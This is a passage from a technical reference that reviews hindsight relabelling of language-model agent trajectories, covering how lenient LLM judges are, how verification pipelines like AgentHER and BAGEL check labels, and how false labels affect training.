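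Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and a judge gets 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures wrong. It rejects two successes and accepts eight failures. Although its two error rates are equal, it makes four times as many generous errors as stingy ones, and 8 of the 26 attempts it accepts are failures (calculated for this reference with invented rates). LMA3's judging call also had equal rates of both errors in a small test, but it could still have wrongly accepted more goals than it wrongly rejected.

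Andrade and colleagues measured both rates on about 1,300 attempts by two agents. One agent completed 47% of its tasks on imitation websites, such as a shop and a forum. The other completed 22% of its tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The judges were multimodal models that were given the screenshots and actions from the whole attempt, but not the agent's reasoning. They labelled each attempt a success, a partial success or a failure, and only "success" counted as accepting it. The researchers compared these verdicts with the benchmarks' own scoring scripts, after correcting clear mistakes in the scripts for the web tasks.

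They found a strong tendency to approve flawed work, which they call *agreement bias*. The table shows five of the models they tested. For the two right-hand columns, each model first saw only the task and the opening screenshot, and described how people usually do such a task. It then judged the attempt with that description available. The error rates are 100% minus the published rates of correct verdicts.

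| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted after describing the task | Successes rejected after describing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 8% | 46% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 49% | 10% |

Without the extra step, every model they tested had a higher rate of false positives than of false negatives. Using a judge from a different model family than the agent did not remove this bias towards false positives. The bias was larger for weaker judges and for attempts by stronger agents, so a large relabeller describing a small agent's attempts, as in Li and colleagues' work, should be less affected. GPT-5 had the smallest bias in the comparison, and stronger models have come out since, so current models probably do better.

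Taking a majority vote across repeated samples did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged successful web attempts correctly 91% of the time, but judged failed attempts correctly only 48% of the time. Voting helps when most samples are right, which was not the case for failed attempts.

The cause is less clear. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may lead models to confuse the truth with what pleases a rater, but their experiments don't test this. A simpler explanation is that failed attempts often look like successful ones with steps missing. In one of their examples, the task is to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searches for the product, puts the first result in the basket and stops, without sorting by price or checking out. A judge that overlooks the missing steps will accept the attempt, whereas overlooking a step in a successful attempt is less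 likely to make it look like a failure. The models could often list what the task required when prompted beforehand, so the improvement in the right-hand columns fits this explanation, though it doesn't rule out the other one.

Lù and colleagues compared 12 language-model judges with their experts' labels. Depending on the judge, between 52.5% and 69.8% of the attempts it accepted were successes according to the experts, so even the best judge was wrong in roughly three in ten of the cases it accepted.

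Their figures also show how much the judges overstated the number of successes. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepted. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes a judge reported for each one the experts found:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{successes reported by the judge}}{\text{successes found by the experts}}$$

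The ratio is above 1 for all 12 judges, ranging from 1.06 to 1.57 (calculated for this reference). Some of this excess may arise because there were more failures than successes to misjudge, so the ratio is weaker evidence of a lean towards generosity than the two separate error rates. The benchmarks' scoring scripts had a ratio of 0.67, which means they missed many attempts that the experts considered successful.

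### When the reference labels are wrong

If a script rejects a real success and a judge accepts it, the judge appears generous even though it is right. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) documents this problem in a later version of the desktop benchmark. Two researchers checked the attempts that the scripts had marked as failures. One found 37 real successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. They found no errors among the attempts that the scripts had passed.

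This could explain some, but probably not most, of the agreement bias on desktop tasks, where Andrade and colleagues don't report correcting the scripts. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 37% of the failed desktop attempts, which is about 107 of 288. Even if 38 of those were real successes, it would have accepted about 27% of the remaining failures, while rejecting only 3% of the successes. This is a rough calculation made for this reference, and it assumes that the scripts make about as many mistakes with one agent as with another.

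Human labels can be generous too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench that the original annotators had marked as successful, and judged eight to be failures. In one, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a screenshot from a phone. The sample is small and the second opinion came from one person. But if the original labels are generous, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators is scored as correct, and the true share of failures among the attempts it accepts is higher than Lù and colleagues report.

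### Judges that are strict, or wrong in both directions

Some judges rarely accept an attempt that didn't fully succeed. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses a judge to score agents in 16 computer applications and to select their training data. Three annotators, who couldn't see the judge's scores, rated 480 attempts that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They rated 475 of the accepted attempts as full successes and none as failures. The other five were partial successes that the judge had counted as complete.

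When the sample was weighted to match how often the judge accepts attempts, the judge agreed with the annotators 97% of the time. The judge was wrong about only 1% of the attempts it accepted, so those can account for only about one of the three percentage points of disagreement. The other two must come from good attempts that it rejected (an inference made for this reference), so its mistakes were usually due to being too strict.

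Another judge was wrong about both good and bad attempts. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer support desk and introduced a single fault into correct runs. A fairly small language model (14 billion parameters) judged whether each run was faulty from the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs.

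This looks like partial success at finding faults. But the judge read exactly the same text for the faulty runs as for the correct runs they came from, so it flagged both equally often. It was therefore rejecting a lot of good work for no reason, while also accepting bad work. Mohammadi proposes measuring a judge by the difference between the two rates:

$$D = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{correct run it came from})$$

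For these four types of fault, $D$ is zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, so $D$ rose to 1. The faults didn't show in the reply, so the model must also have received the steps, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing them. A support desk with scripted correct behaviour is also much easier to judge than an open website. Still, a judge without evidence does not always guess in the agent's favour.

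### What the prompt causes

LMA3's prompt encourages generosity, so if its labels are generous, one can't tell how much of that comes from the model. AgentHER has a similar problem. Ding tells the relabeller to make the trajectory look like a perfect success, but tells the verifier to "be conservative" and not to defer to the relabeller, so the labels that pass reflect both instructions.

Li and colleagues' prompt is closer to neutral, but their relabeller still got about one label in ten wrong. So models make mistakes even without encouragement, although the audit doesn't show whether those mistakes were too generous or too harsh.

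The best evidence of an unprompted lean comes from Andrade and colleagues. They prompted the judge not to assume that the work was correct or incorrect, and they defined success as doing everything the task requires. The lean remained across 28 scoring templates, some of which reworded the labels or reordered the criteria.

The available answers affected how strongly the judgements leaned towards accepting failures. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 53% of failures when it could answer "partial success", and 64% when it had to choose between success and failure. It recognised successes equally well in both cases. On the desktop tasks, the difference was only two percentage points. An option to report partial success probably helps most with near misses like the cooled tomato, and Li and colleagues' templates don't include that option.

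These experiments test judges on tasks chosen before the attempt, whereas a relabeller chooses the goal afterwards. This could make its labels more accurate, because the relabeller can stick to what the record shows most clearly. It could also make the remaining errors harder to spot. An agent that fails an assigned task may end up far from completing it, but a relabeller writes the goal to fit the trajectory, so even a false goal will match most of what happened. Judges are probably most lenient with such near misses.

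## Checking descriptions before training on them

Developers can check a hindsight goal by asking the relabeller's model again, asking a different model, or testing the goal in the environment. Some systems skip this step. Li and colleagues describe no second check in HSL, so the wrong labels, about one in ten, went into training. However, a checker also rejects some good labels and may miss the same things as the relabeller.

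### Asking the same model again

Colas and colleagues describe LMA3's separate judging call as a double check in case the relabeller hallucinates. The call uses the same model, but at temperature 0 and without the relabelling prompt's request for impressive goals. It only checks whether the player achieved each goal and, if so, at which step.

In the second prompt's worked examples, the answer is "no" for five of the ten goals. Two of those five are near misses: "cook a potato", when the player only sliced it, and "move north, then move south", when the player only went north. The relabeller's prompt has no examples of this kind.

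However, the same model relabels and checks, reading the same record each time, and both prompts use the same two example trajectories. In one example, the checker's reasoning repeats the relabeller's error about when the player sliced the potato, although its answer doesn't. Another example rejects "cook an omelet" because "there is no omelet in this game", which nobody could know from five steps of play.

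This overlap matters more if the two calls make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 labels are false, and the judge misjudges 9% of true goals and 9% of false ones, as Colas and colleagues estimated from a small sample. If its mistakes are unrelated to the relabeller's, only about 1% of the accepted labels are false. If it accepts half of the false labels because it misreads the same lines, about 6% are false (both percentages were calculated for this reference). Colas and colleagues don't report how often the judge accepted the relabeller's own false labels, so it isn't clear which percentage is closer.

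*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a same-model check while the agent is still exploring. A language model browses a website in the role of an invented user. After every four actions, up to a limit of 40, the model names a task that the actions so far would complete, and a separate call judges whether they did. If the judgement is negative, the program abandons the episode. This saves a lot of browsing. In a small experiment on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites, the program had abandoned over 60% of episodes by the sixteenth action.

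In NNetNav, the same model acts as labeller and judge. In both roles it reads short summaries of what changed after each action, which it also wrote, rather than the web pages themselves. If a summary wrongly reports that an item went into the basket, the labeller will probably write "add the item to the basket" and the judge will probably accept it. Murty and colleagues call instructions written this way "feasible by definition", but that only holds if the label is true, and they don't report checking the labels by hand.

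### Adding a judge from another model family

Ding's AgentHER adds a judge from a different developer. It handles each failed attempt as follows.

1. The failure detector that screens out unusable attempts gives each one a severity weight between 0 and 1. The program discards any below 0.3, which indicates a major error such as an invented observation.
2. The relabeller, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, writes a new request and gives its confidence in it as a number from 0 to 1.
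3. If that confidence reaches a threshold, which worked best at 0.5, Qwen2.5-72B reads the request and the full trajectory. This is an open-weight model from Alibaba. The program accepts the label if Qwen's confidence also reaches the threshold.
4. If either model falls short, the relabeller tries again, up to three attempts in total.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on 612 WebArena tasks, using GPT-3.5, a fairly weak model, as the agent. The pipeline accepted labels for 2,144 of the failures and cost about three dollars in total. Ding then trained other models on the results and tested them on 200 different tasks.

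A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 26.5% of the test tasks, compared with 17.8% when it trained on the successful attempts alone. Three other models gained between 7.6 and 8.4 points. On ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online software services, the four models gained between 7.6 and 11.4 points.

Ding also removed or replaced parts of the pipeline one at a time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena:

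| Version | Accepted labels that people judged invalid | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| One model as both relabeller and judge | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| No second judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Every severity weight set to 1 | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random requests as labels | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful attempts only | Not applicable | 17.8% |

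In this table, every version that included relabelled failures did better than the version trained on successes alone, even when 15% of the labels were invalid.

In Ding's published algorithm, both models' scores have to reach the same threshold. Setting it to zero, as one row does, switches off the second judge as well and leaves only the relabeller's own yes-or-no verdict on whether its request is valid. So the 15.0% is roughly the relabeller's error rate with no real check on it, and the fall to 22.3% reflects the loss of the second judge as well as the relabeller's confidence score.

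The row with one model in both roles has a similar problem. It appears to use Qwen as the relabeller as well as the judge, so it changes both who writes the labels and whether the judge is independent. This would weaken the conclusion Ding draws from the row, that a judge from another family is better than a second opinion from the same model.

It's also unclear which failure detector produced the main results. Replacing the detector with a language model raised success to 27.4%, which implies the main version used the simpler keyword-matching detector, but the cost figures for the main version already include a language-model call at the detection stage.

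### What the human audit shows

The percentages of invalid labels come from an audit of 200 relabelled trajectories from WebArena. Three PhD students rated each one without seeing the models' confidence scores or the original request, and the majority decided whether the label was valid. The students' ratings agreed well.

The relabeller's confidence reached the threshold for 169 of the labels, and the annotators judged 159 of these valid (94.1%) and 10 invalid. Both models accepted 137 labels, of which 133 were valid (97.1%) and 4 invalid. Because the samples are small, the true share of invalid labels could plausibly be from 3.2% to 10.5% with one judge, and from 1.1% to 7.3% with two (95% confidence intervals calculated for this reference).

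The threshold rejected the other 31 labels, of which the annotators judged 12 (38.7%) to be valid. The counts below of what each check removed are a reconstruction made for this reference, and they assume that the 137 labels are a subset of the 169, as the design suggests.

| | Valid labels | Invalid labels | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either check | 171 | 29 | 14.5% |
| After the relabeller's confidence threshold | 159 | 10 | 5.9% |
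| After the second judge | 133 | 4 | 2.9% |

The first row is close to the 15.0% that Ding reports with the threshold at zero, which suggests that the reconstruction is about right.

The relabeller's own confidence score removed 19 invalid labels and only 12 valid ones. This is some evidence that same-model checks can be useful, since a model's confidence can sometimes help identify which of its own claims are unreliable. The second judge removed 6 invalid labels but also 26 valid ones, so about four out of five of its rejections were mistakes. That may be acceptable when failed attempts are easy to collect, but less so when they are scarce.

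The second judge also accepted four of the ten invalid labels that had got past the relabeller. Ten labels are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result fits Andrade and colleagues' finding that using a judge from another model family didn't remove the bias towards accepting failures. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they may both infer that a cup on a stove is getting hot.

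The audit itself warrants caution because four of its eight published percentages, counting the ones for ToolBench, don't correspond to any whole number of labels. For example, no whole number out of 142 gives 95.6%. Weighting the results could explain this, but Ding doesn't mention any weighting.

The annotators may also have been lenient. Ding prints two accepted labels, for the list of GitLab issues and the "best-rated" restaurant, and both are doubtful for the reasons given earlier. Both models gave them high confidence scores, between 0.83 and 0.91. If only about 3% of accepted labels were invalid by Ding's definition, it would be surprising for both printed examples to have such problems.

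### Retries and the fallback rule

AgentHER's retries give a false label more chances to get through. Suppose an agent achieved nothing, the relabeller writes a different false request each time, and there is a 9% chance that the checks wrongly accept any one of them. The chance that they accept at least one of three is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^3 \approx 0.25$$

or about 25% (calculated for this reference, borrowing the 9% from LMA3's judge). This assumes that the errors are independent. If the judge rejects all three requests for the same good reason, the risk stays closer to 9%. The higher temperature on retries makes the requests more varied, which probably makes the judge's errors more independent and so makes the problem worse.

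Retries seem to have made a large difference to how many labels AgentHER accepted. About 2,240 of the 3,000 failures passed the first stage, and 2,144 of those (96%) ended up with an accepted label. In the audit, both models accepted only 137 of 200 (68.5%). If each attempt had a 68.5% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. So the audit may have covered single attempts, in which case it wouldn't include the extra false labels that retrying lets in. This is an inference made for this reference, and Ding doesn't say how the audit treated retries.

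The algorithm also has a fallback rule that can accept a label the second judge never received. Here is an example with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

1. The relabeller writes a request with a confidence of 0.9. The second judge reads it and rejects it.
2. The relabeller's next request has a confidence of 0.45. This is below the threshold, so the program doesn't show it to the second judge, but it keeps the request as a fallback.
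3. The third request has a confidence of 0.8, and the second judge rejects it.
4. No request has passed both checks, so the program looks at the fallback. The rule requires a confidence of only 80% of the threshold, or 0.4, so the program accepts it.

The request in which the relabeller had the least confidence scores too low to reach the second judge, so the agent trains on it unchecked. Ding mentions this fallback but doesn't report how many labels entered this way. Sending the fallback to the second judge too, or dropping it, would be an easy fix.

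### Did cleaner labels make a better agent?

Adding a second judge raised success from 25.7% to 26.5%, a difference of fewer than two of the 200 test tasks. Ding averaged over three training runs that gave similar results, but repeating the training doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 200 tasks. All four models did a little better with two judges, so the effect may be real, but it is small.

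The gain over training on successes alone is much larger, at 8.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 17. Without a threshold, the gain is 4.5 points, or nine tasks, with an interval from −3 to 12. These intervals were calculated for this reference as if the two agents had attempted separate sets of tasks. They attempted the same ones, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The main gain also appeared in all four models and on both benchmarks, while Ding tested the no-threshold version with only one model. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that even the noisiest labels helped.

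Ding presents random requests as harmful because training with them scored 6.1 points below the full pipeline. But it also scored 2.6 points above training on successes alone. That gain is harder to explain if relabelling helps mainly because the labels are true, since a random request will rarely match the trajectory. One explanation is that the extra trajectories teach the agent skills that don't depend on the request, such as how to write a valid command or use a search box. But training on the same failures with their original requests gave only 13.9%. Ding doesn't make clear whether that version also included the successful attempts, so it may not be a fair comparison.

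If much of the benefit doesn't depend on the labels, a rise in overall success is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. An agent could get better at using websites in general while learning that certain requests mean something easier than they do.

### How much noise an agent can tolerate

Ding offers a formula for when training on imperfect labels should still help. Let $p$ be the share of accepted labels that are valid, $\Delta$ the gain in success if every label were valid, and $\varepsilon$ a limit on the harm from invalid ones, measured on the same scale. The expected gain is then at least

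$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

This is positive when $\varepsilon$ is less than $\frac{p}{1-p}\Delta$. With $p = 0.971$, training helps as long as an invalid label does less than about 33 times as much harm as a valid label does good. With one judge, the limit is about 16 times.

The formula does not give the size of $\varepsilon$, but two rows of the ablation allow a rough estimate. Compared with training on successes alone, the full pipeline gained 8.7 points with 97.1% valid labels, and the version with no threshold gained 4.5 points with 85%. If every invalid label does the same harm, these figures give $\Delta \approx 9.7$ and $\varepsilon \approx 25$, so an invalid label does about 2.6 times as much harm as a valid one does good (calculated for this reference). This ratio is well within the margins above, and the same estimates predict the scores of the one-judge and same-model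 versions to within about a quarter of a point.

The estimate is wrong for random requests. With nearly all labels invalid, it predicts a drop of about 25 points in success, but success could fall by at most 17.8 points and actually rose by 2.6. So invalid labels don't all do the same harm. A random request probably teaches the agent little, whereas an invalid label that has passed a check is a plausible description of something that didn't happen. The agent in Cideron and colleagues' experiment with swapped words also tolerated a lot of random error.

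Ding states that the formula assumes errors are independent and do limited harm, and he calls it a plausibility argument rather than a guarantee. Generous descriptions are likely to violate the independence assumption. If 29 of 1,000 accepted labels are invalid, $p$ is 0.971 overall. But if the relabeller writes "heat a cup of water" whenever a cup lands on a cold stove, all 29 could be about that one goal. If only 10 other trajectories show water actually heating, $p$ for that goal is 10/39, or about 26%, which can't be seen from the overall average. Training on the goal would then be sure to help only if an invalid label did less than about a third as much harm as a valid one did good.

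Errors may also build up over repeated rounds of relabelling and training. Ding used the trained Qwen2.5-7B to collect new failures, relabelled them, and trained again on all the data so far. Success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that received an accepted label fell from 71.5% to 68.4% and then 66.0%. Ding attributes the fall to the agent improving, so that its remaining failures are harder to relabel.

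At least some of the improvement may come from more data. When Ding relabelled 5,000 failures in a single round, the success rate was already 27.2%. He reports no audit of labels from the later rounds, so it isn't known whether those labels became less accurate. From the second round on, the agent and the second judge both came from the Qwen family, which may have made the judge less independent.

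These results all come from a single-author preprint. A limited search of preprints for this report found no independent replication. Ding has released code, so others can test the fallback rule and repeat the audit.

### Giving the description back as an instruction

A judge that only reads the record can't learn anything the record leaves out. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, collect new evidence by asking an agent to carry out the description. BAGEL works like this:

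1. An agent explores a website or a set of software tools without any instruction.
2. A labeller reads the trajectory and writes an instruction that would explain it.
3. A filter judges whether the trajectory satisfies the instruction. If it does, the program saves the pair.
4. If it does not, an agent receives the instruction and tries to follow it, which produces a new trajectory. The program returns to step 2 with this trajectory, for up to five rounds.

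Google's language model PaLM 2 performs every role. When a new task arrives, the program places the most relevant saved pairs in the agent's prompt as examples. It doesn't use the saved pairs for training.

Having an agent carry out the label as an instruction can repair a bad label as well as expose it. Suppose the labeller writes "heat a cup of water on the stove" after the agent sets a cup on a cold stove. A competent agent given this instruction will turn on the stove, and the label will be true of the new trajectory. If the agent fails in some obvious way, the labeller can try again to describe what happened.

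Murty and colleagues tested BAGEL on the ten tasks that were hardest for their agent in MiniWoB++, a collection of small practice web pages. The average score, out of 100, was 46.8 without examples, 53.0 with examples that the program labelled and filtered once, and 61.0 with repeated rounds. Repeated rounds also helped on questions that required tools such as databases and calculators, though by less.

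However, BAGEL still relies on a language model to judge the new trajectory. Murty and colleagues describe how the trajectories change from one round to the next:

$$p_k(\tau) = \sum_{\tau',\,g'} p_{k-1}(\tau')\; p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau')\; p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g')$$

Here $p_k(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ after $k$ rounds. To produce $\tau$, the program starts from an earlier trajectory $\tau'$, the labeller describes it as $g'$, and the agent follows $g'$. This favours trajectories that are easy to describe and that the agent can carry out, but the formula doesn't measure whether $\tau$ satisfies $g'$.

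If the labeller and the agent make the same mistake about a goal, repeating the process won't help. An agent that treats putting a cup on the stove as heating it will do so again, and a labeller that makes the same mistake will write the same instruction. The filter, which is the same model, may well accept the pair. Stopping at the first acceptance carries the same risk as AgentHER's retries. With a 9% chance of wrongly accepting a bad pair, five rounds would let one through about 38% of the time if the errors were independent and no round produced a good pair (calculated for this reference).

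Murty and colleagues checked the saved pairs by hand and removed those that did not achieve their instruction when executed, which raised the agent's score on the ten MiniWoB++ tasks by a further 7 points. They don't report how many pairs they removed, but this is some of the best available evidence that checking against the environment catches errors that a language model misses, and that removing them is worthwhile.

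In another of their experiments, however, much of the benefit of the examples didn't depend on the descriptions being right, as with AgentHER's random requests. For the tool-use questions, they shuffled the examples in the prompt so that each instruction appeared with the wrong trajectory. The agent scored 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the correct pairs, and still did better than without examples. The examples may have helped mostly by showing the agent how to call each tool.

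Running an instruction again doesn't always produce better data. In one NNetNav experiment, Murty and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the original trajectories with new ones, made by giving each instruction to the same large model. A small agent trained on the new trajectories completed 6.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 7.2% for one trained on the originals. On MiniWoB++, the average scores were 36 with the new trajectories and 48 with the originals. Murty and colleagues suggest that the order matters, since the original actions came before the instruction and the new ones came after it. A simpler possibility is that the large model often failed to follow the instructions. BAGEL partly avoids this problem by writing a new description of each new trajectory and filtering the results.

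NNetNav's main version also re-runs instructions, but this is unlikely to expose a false label. The program makes two more attempts at each instruction, scores them and the original trajectory with the same-model judge, and keeps the best. As Murty and colleagues describe it, the score is either 0 or 1, and the program saves the original only if it scored 1. So even if both new attempts fail, the program keeps the instruction with its original trajectory. Treating two failures as a warning that the label may be false would be more informative.

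A failed re-run doesn't prove that a label is false, because the agent may have got lucky the first time. Discarding every label that fails would therefore remove some of the rare successes that hindsight relabelling is supposed to save. A successful re-run only shows that the goal is achievable. The original trajectory may still have fallen short of it, so the program should train on the new trajectory.

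Some actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, are also unsafe to repeat just to test a description. Murty and colleagues did not let their agent log in or submit content on live websites, so it couldn't have tested a description such as "post a comment". Re-running is better suited to simulated environments that a program can reset.

### Testing the end state with a program

A program can sometimes check a description without a language model. A kitchen simulator that tracks temperature could confirm whether the water got hot, even if the text never mentions it. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the description sounds, and it gives the same answer every time.

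Some existing systems could probably use more of these tests. ALFWorld already has code that checks whether an agent has completed each kind of task in HSL's templates. In principle, that code could also test the hindsight goals, and it would have rejected the claim that the tomato was cooled, since the tomato never went into the fridge. Li and colleagues chose not to use the environment's reward when relabelling, because such signals are often noisy or hard to obtain outside a benchmark.

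The main difficulty is coverage, because Colas and colleagues wrote exact tests for only 69 goals, compared with LMA3's roughly 9,000 descriptions. Many of the descriptions reword the same achievements, so the tests cover more than 69 of them, but someone still has to match "grab the apple" to the test for "pick up the apple". If a language model does the matching, it can make a generous mistake at that step.

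A test of the final state also misses anything that depends on earlier events. To check "use the oven for the second time", a program would have to count the oven's uses in the record. Tests can be too strict as well. The scoring scripts discussed earlier rejected dozens of attempts that people considered successful. This error is usually less harmful than accepting a failure, but it still wastes good data.

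A program can check only some parts of most open-ended goals. For "hide the apple in the cupboard", it can confirm that the apple is in the cupboard and the door is closed, but whether this counts as hiding is a matter of judgement. The cautious choice is therefore to train on "put the apple in the cupboard and close the door".

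## Turning descriptions into training data

Once a program accepts a hindsight goal, it can replay the attempt with a reward, train the agent to imitate the attempt, train it to associate the attempt with the new goal instead of the old one, or write a lesson into a memory that the agent reads later. A false label does different damage in each case. Some memory systems also record what the agent *could* have achieved, which the trajectory alone can't confirm.

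### Replaying the attempt with a reward

In replay, the program cuts the trajectory at the step where the relabeller marks the goal as reached. It rewards the last action and stores the result alongside the original attempt. Gaven, Romac and colleagues (2024) do this in *SAC-GLAM* with an agent that is itself a small language model, Flan-T5-base. The agent plays a text game with tasks such as "Grow green mouse then grow blue rose", and at each step it chooses from a list of actions, such as going to an object or grasping it.

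The system has an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions according to how likely the language model is to write each one after reading the observation and the goal. The critic estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and training moves the actor towards actions with high estimates. Relabelled steps make up half of every training batch.

The labels in this system come from the game's built-in "social partner", not from a language model. The game is a text version of Colas and colleagues' two-dimensional world. On average over four runs of 400,000 steps, the agent needed fewer steps to learn with relabelling than without it. So the experiment shows that a language-model agent can learn by replay, but not what happens when the labels are false.

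The critic's learning rule suggests an answer. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, Gaven and colleagues train the critic towards the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 Q_{t+3}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $Q_{t+3}$ is the critic's own estimate three steps later, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent with the goal "heat a cup of water on the stove" is holding a full cup. It could turn on the stove and then put the cup down, which earns a reward of 1 one step later and so is worth 0.9. Or it could put the cup straight on the cold stove. If a false label has given that action a reward of 1, it is worth 1, and the agent learns to skip turning on the stove. (This example and its numbers were made up for this reference.)

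Other attempts can correct the error if their rewards come from an accurate source, which an autotelic agent may not have. If half of the stored examples of using the cold stove have a reward of 1 and the other half have a reward of 0, the critic's estimate settles near 0.5, and turning on the stove becomes the better choice again.

Some systems avoid the problem by not asking a model for a description. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels failed attempts at arithmetic tasks by computing the result of the model's steps and making it the new target. If the target was 24 and the steps give 22, the new target is 22. This label is true as long as a program computes the result instead of copying the model's stated answer.

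*RELACE* (2026) uses the final observation as the hindsight target, then compares the scores the model gives each of its past actions with and without knowledge of that outcome. If the observation mentions only a cup on a stove, it adds no false sentence about hot water to the prompt, although the model might still assume that the water is hot.

### Imitating the attempt

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward. The program shows the model a goal and the history so far, and adjusts the model so that the action the agent took becomes more likely. In HSL, Li and colleagues calculate the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for each relabelled example as

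$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -z_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{t-1}, o_t, I')$$

Here $T$ is the number of actions, $I'$ is the hindsight goal, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the agent assigns to action $a_t$ after the earlier steps $\tau_{t-1}$ and the new observation $o_t$. The relabeller sets $z_t$ to 1 if the action was relevant to the goal and to 0 otherwise. For example, an agent looking for a cup may have opened six drawers before it put a mug in the fridge. With masking, the agent still sees those drawers in the history, but it doesn't learn to open them when the goal is to put a mug in the fridge.

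The total loss gives the relabelled examples a weight of 0.3 and the benchmark's own demonstrations a weight of 0.7:

$$L = 0.3\,L_{\text{relabelled}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{demonstrations}}$$

The program keeps only the latest 100 relabelled examples and collects 18 new attempts after each training step. If every attempt produced one label, it would keep each example for five or six steps. A single false label therefore disappears quickly, but the relabeller can repeat the mistake on a later attempt.

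With the full set of demonstrations, adding HSL to ordinary fine-tuning raised success in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 78.4% to 97.8%. The averages over three runs were similar. The gains were smaller in PlanCraft, where success rose from 70.0% to 75.1%, and in WebShop, where the average score rose from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Li and colleagues explain that a WebShop attempt ends with one purchase and so can achieve only one goal, whereas an agent doing household chores often completes several by accident.

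Training on more of the agent's own behaviour doesn't explain the gain in ALFWorld. When the researchers fine-tuned the agent on its own successful attempts without relabelling them, it averaged 57.5% in unfamiliar rooms, lower than after training on the demonstrations alone.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows success in unfamiliar rooms with different numbers of demonstrations.

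| Version | 800 demonstrations | 1,600 demonstrations | All (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Full HSL | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| Every example equally likely to be sampled | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| No masking of irrelevant actions | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| Only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

With 800 demonstrations, relabelling without masking added only three percentage points, so a true label is not enough to make an attempt a good demonstration. Li and colleagues think masking matters most here because a weaker agent often goes back and forth, and without masking it learns to do this more. The effect of the sampling weights is less certain. Removing them lowered the results by four to eight points, and the full method's results varied by about two points between runs.

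The damage from a false label depends partly on whether the agent or the simulator ends the attempt. In the cooled-tomato example, taking and cooling the tomato were correct steps towards the false goal, and only the last step was missing. In ALFWorld, the simulator ends the attempt when the task is complete, so imitating these steps doesn't teach the agent to stop early. This may be one reason HSL worked so well even though about one label in ten was wrong, but nobody has tested this explanation.

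A web agent usually decides when to stop, and its final reply is one of the actions it learns to imitate. A false label, such as the one for the GitLab issues, is therefore likely to do more damage.

### What the theory covers

Li and colleagues support HSL with a theorem about how far the agent's choices can be from those of an ideal agent. The theorem measures this distance, $\Delta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, it states that

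$$\Delta \leq L_E + C\kappa\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}L_H} + C\delta, \qquad C = 2(T-1)$$

$L_E$ and $L_H$ are low when the agent closely imitates the demonstrations and the relabelled attempts. The factor $\kappa$ is larger when the relabelled attempts poorly cover the situations an ideal agent would face. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much the actions in the relabelled data differ from ideal ones.

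False labels can increase $\delta$, and imitating the same data more closely doesn't reduce it. A corollary of the theorem is that if two agents fit the demonstrations equally well, the limit on $\Delta$ is lower for the one that fits the relabelled data better. This holds even if the labels are false, because $\delta$ is the same for both agents, so the corollary doesn't show that it is safe to train on whatever the relabeller writes.

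The limit is also very loose. ALFWorld attempts can last 40 steps, which makes $C$ equal to 78. When $\delta$ is above about 0.013, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and rules nothing out (calculated for this reference). The theorem gives a reason to want accurate labels and efficient attempts, but developers can't use it to work out how many errors are acceptable.

Li and colleagues also point out that a relabelled goal may be harmful or useless to the user. If an agent deletes a folder by mistake, "delete the folder" is an accurate label, and training on it makes the agent better at deleting folders. They suggest comparing each new goal with the user's instruction and using a separate model to filter out malicious goals.

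### Larger claims may get more weight

The relabeller finds easy goals more often than hard ones, so HSL doesn't sample its examples equally. Each example has the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n$$

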